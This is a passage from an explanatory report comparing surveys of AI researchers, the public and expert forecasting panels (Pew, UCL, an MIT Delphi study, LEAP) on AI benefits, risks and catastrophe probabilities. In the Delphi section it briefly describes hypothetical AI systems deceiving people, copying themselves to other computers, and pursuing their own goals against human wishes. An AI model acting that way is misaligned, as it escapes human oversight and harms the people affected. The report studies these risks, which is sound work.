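The AI Impacts questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Most also had no time limit, whereas people usually worry about things that are happening or seem close. The two surveys also used different sampling frames. The low share is good evidence that few researchers had extinction foremost in mind in 2024, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

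A probability helps a policymaker decide whether a risk is large enough to justify an expensive precaution, but it can be hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Reading the estimate as a measured failure rate gives it too much precision, but an official who dismisses it as a guess still has to propose a lower number and explain why it is better founded.

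A ranking of worries shows which problems researchers are likely to raise unprompted, and so where a government would find many of them ready to help. It can also reveal worries, such as hype, that a survey's designers would have left off a list. It does not measure the size of any harm. A ministry that divided its budget in proportion to the UCL answers would spend three times as much on malicious use as on existential risk without comparing the damage either could do.

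O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already clearly concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The case for acting on present harms is strong on its own. But the choice between present and future risks also depends on how likely and severe the future ones are, and the UCL survey had no questions about either.

### Researchers and the British public

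More than half of the researchers (54%) thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks, Tech Brew reports. O’Donovan and colleagues compared these answers with a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency:

| View of AI | Researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
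| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups were much closer on harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The next most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among the researchers. The team found no substantial differences between its UK respondents and the rest on the major issues.

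People who expect benefits from AI can also see serious risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Similarly, AI Impacts found that many optimists also thought there was a real chance of a terrible outcome.

Some apparent gaps between the groups come from "don't know" answers. Among university researchers, 47% wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public in another poll. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of researchers. Without those answers, the share is about 49% in both groups.

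In the same survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Researchers who were content with the pace of development in 2024 could also have disagreed, so the result doesn't show that four in ten wanted to slow down. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Only one in twenty of them named that worry, so those who did may not be the ones who favoured fast development.

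Two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. In the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), researchers also considered it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They disagreed with the public about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

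All of these answers predate the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the new models and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The 3% dates from the summer of 2024 and could be higher or lower now. The public figures are older still. RAi UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, reports from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults that attitudes to AI had become more negative over three years. If researchers' views have not also become more negative, the gap on benefits is now wider than UCL measured.

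### Pew's experts and American adults

Pew's comparison is cleaner than UCL's because Pew surveyed both groups itself, within a few months, and asked them many of the same questions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October.

Pew's experts had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included large technical meetings, trade shows such as the AI Summit New York, events on government and law, and two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, which Margaret Mitchell had criticised the AI Impacts survey for leaving out. Pew's definition of an expert is broader than that survey's because it includes people who sell or regulate AI as well as people who build it.

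For its expert survey, Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. The first invitations drew very few replies. Pew then waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on a random half of 400 people before offering it to everyone. For the public, it used a standing panel recruited from random home addresses. Of the panel members it contacted, 91% answered, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left. Pew could adjust the public's answers to match the US population by age, education, party and other traits. It could not do this for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Pew warns that the expert results represent only the people who replied.

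Experts and the public differed most on AI's benefits and on work. The figures below for medical care and the economy are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the Pew data.

| View | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
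| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

The public was less hostile to AI than it may seem from the first row. About a third of adults expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, another third expected it to be equally good and bad, and 16% were unsure.

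The gender make-up of the expert sample accounts for only a little of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive impact. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but they also have more to gain from it, and the survey cannot separate those explanations.

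Pew did not ask about extinction, and its closest question was how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. In the full results from Pew Research Center, 20% of experts and 35% of adults called this extremely or very likely. Adding "somewhat likely" raises the shares to 50% and 67%. Pew did not define major harm, so a respondent could have been thinking of fatal accidents, lost livelihoods or a war. The public was more worried than the experts, but the answers can't be converted into a probability of any particular catastrophe.

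Experts and the public agreed on several specific problems. McClain and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 70% of experts and 66% of adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group about biased decisions. The main exception was job loss, which highly concerned 25% of experts and 56% of adults. Few in either group expected AI to be good for elections or the news. Similar shares of experts (57%) and adults (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

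### Too much regulation or too little

On policy, experts and the public agreed most closely when Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI in the United States, or not far enough.

| Greater concern | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Government will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Government will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

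The chapter's text swaps the two "not sure" shares, so the figures here follow Pew's full tables. Among people who chose a side, 67% of experts and 73% of adults worried more about too little regulation than too much. Experts were somewhat more divided than the public, but both groups clearly leaned the same way despite their very different expectations of AI. Among adults, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans leaned this way.

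Answers to this question do not show which rules anyone wanted. One person may have been thinking of privacy, another of deepfakes and a third of testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. The question was also about regulating the use of AI, while many proposed safeguards for frontier AI apply to developers before anyone uses the model. The result therefore supports the general claim that most of these experts feared too little government action more than too much, but it is not evidence that they supported any specific safeguard.

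Both groups also answered before the November 2024 presidential election, and their fears depended on what they expected the government to do. The public leaned the same way, though less strongly, in a survey covering all 50 states reported by Stanford HAI. In that survey, 41% of respondents said federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far.

Many experts and members of the public wanted more regulation, but in Pew's survey 53% of experts and 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares, 55% of experts and 59% of adults, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, distrust of companies was more common at universities (60%) than in the private sector (39%).

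## A Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a written scale of harm, whereas Pew left "major harm" undefined. They asked how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030 for each of 24 AI risks. The team, led from MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and the University of Queensland in Australia, published the results in June 2026. In the best-known result, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, if nobody takes new measures against them.

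### The panel and its three rounds

The team tracked 826 invitations to people in its own database and to colleagues they recommended, and 163 of those people completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the other 109 panellists (40%) came through the public self-nomination form or professional networks. Nearly all the panellists (269) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes took part, according to the project's results page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

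The panellists study AI risk for a living, so their answers don't show what AI researchers in general think. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than the rest of the field. Panellists also chose which risks to rate, because the team asked them to judge severity only where they had relevant knowledge. Someone who has spent years studying a risk knows more about it than others do, but probably also thinks it unusually serious. The number of panellists rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

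The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. In the first round, panellists gave ratings and could add their reasons. They later saw charts of how everyone had answered, other people's anonymous comments and a language model's summary of those comments. They could then change their ratings or keep their earlier answers, which were already filled in on the form.

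The comments show that some panellists changed their ratings and others refused to. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to failures among interacting AI systems, and switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Another, who thought every group in the AI industry highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A written reason for a change suggests persuasion more than conformity, but most changes of a point or two on a scale come with no explanation. Fifty-eight people also dropped out, and if those who disagreed with the group were more likely to leave, the last round would overstate the panel's agreement. The team has published its data, so other researchers can check how far the answers moved.

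### Twenty-four risks and one scale of harm

The study's list of risks came from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected existing lists of AI risks and sorted their contents into common categories. By the time of the Delphi paper, the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 lists, in 24 categories. Some are familiar harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. Others are possible future harms, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals against human wishes. The team calls this misalignment, and it is the category closest to loss of control.

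Some categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by writing malware or designing a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, such as deceive people or copy itself to other computers, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Two other categories, "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing one another) and "governance failure", mainly describe why other harms happen.

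For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The team defined every level in ten areas, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
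| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an early version, catastrophe started at $10 billion, but the six people who tested the survey thought that was too low, and some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold and left the gap rather than add a sixth level. One panellist asked which box to use for a loss in the gap.

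Panellists also had to decide for themselves how to count financial losses. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently having divided $100 billion by the five years the survey covered. On that reading, a catastrophe is already under way, because losses can add up to one without any single disaster. Another noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if AI made society richer overall. A third asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

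### What the 10% refers to

The percentages below are the average chance that panellists gave to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments take no further measures aimed at AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
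| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. They warrant a little more caution than the other figures because the site's account of the panel's top concerns differs from the paper's. Inequality and unemployment also belongs near the top, at 11% after mitigations.

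Six risks were below 10%. AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from them because the scale could not record harm to an AI system. The five risks with the highest average severity, a measure that uses all five levels of harm, were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

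The panel disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval around the mean runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. With about 84 people answering, that implies a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of roughly 29 percentage points, which is larger than the mean itself. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority with very high estimates probably pulled the mean up to about 21%, above what the typical panellist gave. The spread also suggests that three rounds of feedback produced little conformity on this question. The count of 18 risks above 10% is based on averages, so it doesn't show that most experts put each of those risks that high. The count is also inexact, since the interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and the team says that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

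The estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, even with mitigations. This is hard to reconcile with some of the comments. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that AI welfare, as the survey described it, was "nothing", and another thought a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years. The answer form may partly explain the mismatch. A person who spread the 100 points evenly would put 20 on catastrophe, and people who are unsure often leave a few points in every box.

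A bigger difficulty is that the scale puts a loss of $100 billion on the same catastrophic level as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 per death. Such a loss is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and it is far more likely than a million deaths. A virus that killed 900,000 people would count only as severe under physical harm, while a large enough wave of online fraud would count as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech notes on the study's data site that when several types of harm were possible, panellists were to use the highest level that any of them reached. A 21% answer could therefore refer almost entirely to financial losses.

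Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. Panellists gave one number for all ten areas of harm, so nobody can tell how much of it concerned deaths. The study therefore doesn't show that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI-enabled weapons killing a million people by 2030. The team cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Much of the gap between those figures and 21% could come from the different thresholds. The question put to security practitioners, covered in a later section, used a threshold of ten million deaths.

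The 24 estimates also can't be added up. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but they clearly are not. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a virus. That one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If all the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than the largest estimate, 21.5%. The survey is therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 21.5% to near certainty.

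MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the figures. The University of Queensland (2026) was less careful in its release and presented the result as a single chance of catastrophe from AI, 10% or more over five years. The study team never asked the experts for an overall probability.

Panellists could also pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If people had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice the support expected by chance. The top two risks also had high severity ratings, and they stayed near the top when everyone could vote, so those ratings don't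 just reflect specialists promoting their own subject.

### How much mitigation would help

The expected severity of every risk fell in the pragmatic mitigations scenario. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

The largest drops, of about ten percentage points, were for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start high have further to fall, so it helps to compare the drops proportionally. The panel's estimate fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by a little under half for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. It fell by less than a third for environmental harm, though at most a few dozen people rated that risk. Panellists mostly gave economic explanations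 for the risks that stayed high. One wrote that power centralization persists because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it, which a technical fix would not change.

Competitive dynamics ranked among the easiest risks to reduce, which is odd because the team also argues that competition discourages companies from taking precautions. The wording of the scenario may explain this. Panellists had to assume that companies and governments make an effort, and if they all did so, the race would already have eased. The 7% is therefore an estimate of the danger if they act, not of how likely they are to act. At least one panellist did think action would be easy, and suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another's safety standards.

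The team kept its description of mitigations short on purpose, because it feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. The cost was that panellists imagined quite different policies:

- One had in mind limits on computing power, mandatory tests before a model's release and reporting of incidents.
- Another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security.
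- A third, who was rating the loss of human autonomy, thought of labels showing where content came from, the removal of harmful material and screens that offer users a choice.

The packages were so different that the average can't be credited to any one of them. A panellist also noticed that people tended to take off a round five or ten points, and wondered how much of that was habit. The same people rated both scenarios, and few would say that efforts to reduce a risk leave it unchanged. The drops are good evidence that these experts think the risks can be reduced, but poor evidence of how much. The experts were not asked which measures would work or what they would cost. In other surveys, experts have answered questions about individual developer safeguards.

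### Who should act and who would be hurt

The panel rated seven groups on a five-point scale for how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had median ratings that high for most of them. Users and the wider public had the highest vulnerability ratings, also mostly 4 or 5. Panellists gave the public little responsibility because, as one argued, the public has no means of reducing the risks. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable group, usually giving them a 2.

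Experts agreed most at the extremes. Where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met the team's consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The paper's supplement gives a looser version of that rule, requiring more than 50% of answers to fall exactly on the median instead of more than 60%, so whether borderline ratings counted as consensus may depend on which version the team used.

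A few panellists rejected the majority's view of responsibility altogether. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should carry more of the blame, because manufacturers who had to answer for stabbings would sell only blunt knives. Another said that employers who replace staff with chatbots should answer for it themselves, since nobody holds makers of solar panels responsible for lost jobs in coal mining. A third rated governments "minimally responsible" on the ground that a judge is not responsible for crimes, which implies that a regulator's job is to make others deal with the risk.

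That last objection points to a weakness in the question. The team defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, but asked for a single rating. One person might have given governments a 5 because they ought to act, and another because their inaction causes the harm. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement here is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

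The team also argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit. It mentions regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules as possible remedies. This is a standard argument in economics and may well be right, but it is the team's own. The panel said who should deal with the risks but did not vote on any of these remedies. According to MIT Sloan, the team will next examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their response matches the experts' level of concern.

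Panellists thought information, national security and finance were the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. Information includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, which are exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy. Finance is exposed to fraud and to attacks on AI systems. Health care scored high on the risks of privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance on AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the data or their interpretation.

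Hotels, farming and entertainment got lower ratings, but broad categories can hide vulnerable organisations. The "accommodation, food, and other services" sector, for example, includes charities and religious groups. One panellist who rated this sector higher cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including missing persons and families separated by war.

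### Would other industries tolerate a 10% risk?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably lead to compulsory measures. They cite two such frameworks, the dam safety guidelines of the US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers. In the MIT Sloan release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, extends the comparison to nuclear power and aviation.

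Ten percent over five years is about 2% a year, and no regulator would license a dam with a 2% yearly chance of killing a million people. The panel's estimates are not directly comparable with dam guidelines, though, because they include financial losses and damage to institutions as well as deaths. Each estimate also covers a whole class of harms across the world and averages personal judgments about events with few or no precedents, whereas a dam guideline applies to one structure, with a known population downstream, whose possible failures engineers can study.

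How much these differences matter depends on whether the 10% refers to financial losses or deaths. If it is all financial, a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year, which many governments would accept from a technology with large benefits. But if just one hundredth of the 10% refers to a million deaths, the expected toll is 1,000 lives over five years from one of 24 risks, and a safety regulator would be unlikely to call that tolerable. The comparison with other industries therefore holds even if most panellists were thinking mainly about money, provided that a small part of their estimate was about mass death and that the estimate is not far too high. Neither condition can be confirmed from the survey, because it did not separate deaths from financial losses and its panel has no record of forecasting accuracy.

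## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks AI experts for forecasts that it can later check against what happened. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Just over half were specialists in such threats, and the rest were superforecasters.

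The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%.

Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and a reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

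A smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, had similar trouble. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that events would soon answer and that might change someone's mind, but the answer to even the best one was expected to close only a little of the gap.

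### What the tournament's forecasters got right

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
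| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions, so the AI results alone don't justify putting more trust in the experts' higher extinction estimate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They seem to have expected faster technical change in general, which would explain why they were closer on AI but not on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally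 accurate.

Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, so picking out the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the argument about extinction. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, which is a reason to report medians from a panel like this one.

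### Who is on the panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, list the people who completed at least one of the first three surveys:

| Group | People | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers |
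| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists and authors of work on AI and technology |
| AI policy specialists | 119 | Think tanks and research institutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the forecasting company Good Judgment |
| US public | about 1,400 | Mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies |

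The 339 experts include 20 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not meant to represent everyone who works on AI.

Of the 4,013 people on the institute's expanded lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. Most of the other panellists probably joined through colleagues' recommendations. About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among invitees, though the institute counted anyone working on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

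Murphy and colleagues give less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, and say that this hardly changes the results. Weighting can correct for traits the institute recorded, such as age and employer, but not for a difference in opinion between, for example, the laboratory employees who joined and those who declined.

Each survey has five or six questions, and experts receive $2,000 for a full year. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and superforecasters spent 90, compared with about 15 minutes for a typical expert questionnaire. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute gives prizes for the best explanations.

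### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

If humanity survives to 2100, the expert who gave extinction a 3% chance and the superforecaster who gave it 0.38% will both have nearly perfect Brier scores, so their scores on that question will show little about who forecasts better. Dozens of questions about the next few years can show which forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate change. Asking the same people again also shows whether they have changed their minds.

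LEAP pays accuracy prizes under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a panellist thinks an event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 10% to seem level-headed, or 50% to seem worried, raises the expected score to 0.25.

Panellists usually give three numbers when they forecast a quantity. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%. A result of 25% would be within the expected range, but 60% would be a clear miss.

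The Forecasting Research Institute writes detailed rules in advance for deciding each outcome, and these can exclude events that a casual reader would count. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

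Some questions had problems despite clear rules. Panellists answering the question about work hours saw a current figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper, but a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The institute also dropped a question about AI in schools because many people had misread it.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The most disputed result came from a question in the first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or outperforms the best people at mental and physical work. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened, so the answer depends on panellists' judgment as well as on events. The experts' average answer for rapid progress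 was 23%.

The first version of the white paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that the question had asked for a share of votes, not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

A panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happened and 20% to call progress rapid even if it wasn't. Their best forecast of the vote share would be 0.23 × 90% plus 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Another panellist could be certain that progress will not be rapid, but answer 23% because they expect that share of colleagues to say otherwise. The two answers would match the panellists' beliefs about progress only if everyone on the future panel judged correctly.

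The institute chose the odd wording so that forecasts could be scored by counting votes. A direct forecast of whether progress was rapid could not be scored, because people may still disagree about that in 2030. Ezra Karger, one of the white paper's authors, also argued that asking about the group separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what the other experts will say. titotal accepted that scoreable questions are useful, but proposed asking first for the person's own probability and then for a forecast of the panel's verdict.

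After the criticism, the institute corrected the wording wherever the paper cited the result. The paper now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it does not show what panellists meant by their answers. At least one superforecaster admitted having misread the question, and the white paper had mixed up the two readings, so other panellists probably misread it too. The figure is weak evidence on either reading. Karger replied, fairly, that each of the paper's main findings rests on several questions, and titotal agreed that this error does not invalidate them.

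A summary of the fifth wave drew a similar complaint in February 2026. It called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because they expected AI to beat their record on a forecasting test by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) pointed out that many of them thought such a win would mean little, since the test includes many data-heavy questions on weather, sport and finance and gives AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the full report did include this caveat and the summary left it out.

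### Early results against the forecasts

In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

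A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems. The earlier leaders had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck can change the score a great deal, and five out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The miss still counts under the question's rules, because the institute says the final result can't now be lower than 33%. The tournament's misses on AI were in the same direction.

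These results cover only a handful of questions, and they measure what AI can do rather than what harm it causes. They give some reason to suspect that the panel's dates for new capabilities are too late. They are much less useful for judging its estimates of deaths or financial losses, which also depend on how people use AI and how governments respond.

### The wave of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the institute published the results of its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Panellists used a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

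Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore thought it 70% likely that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports how the average expected level moved among people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
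| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. The groups therefore converged more on this question after nine months of new evidence than they had on extinction after four months of argument in 2022. However, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

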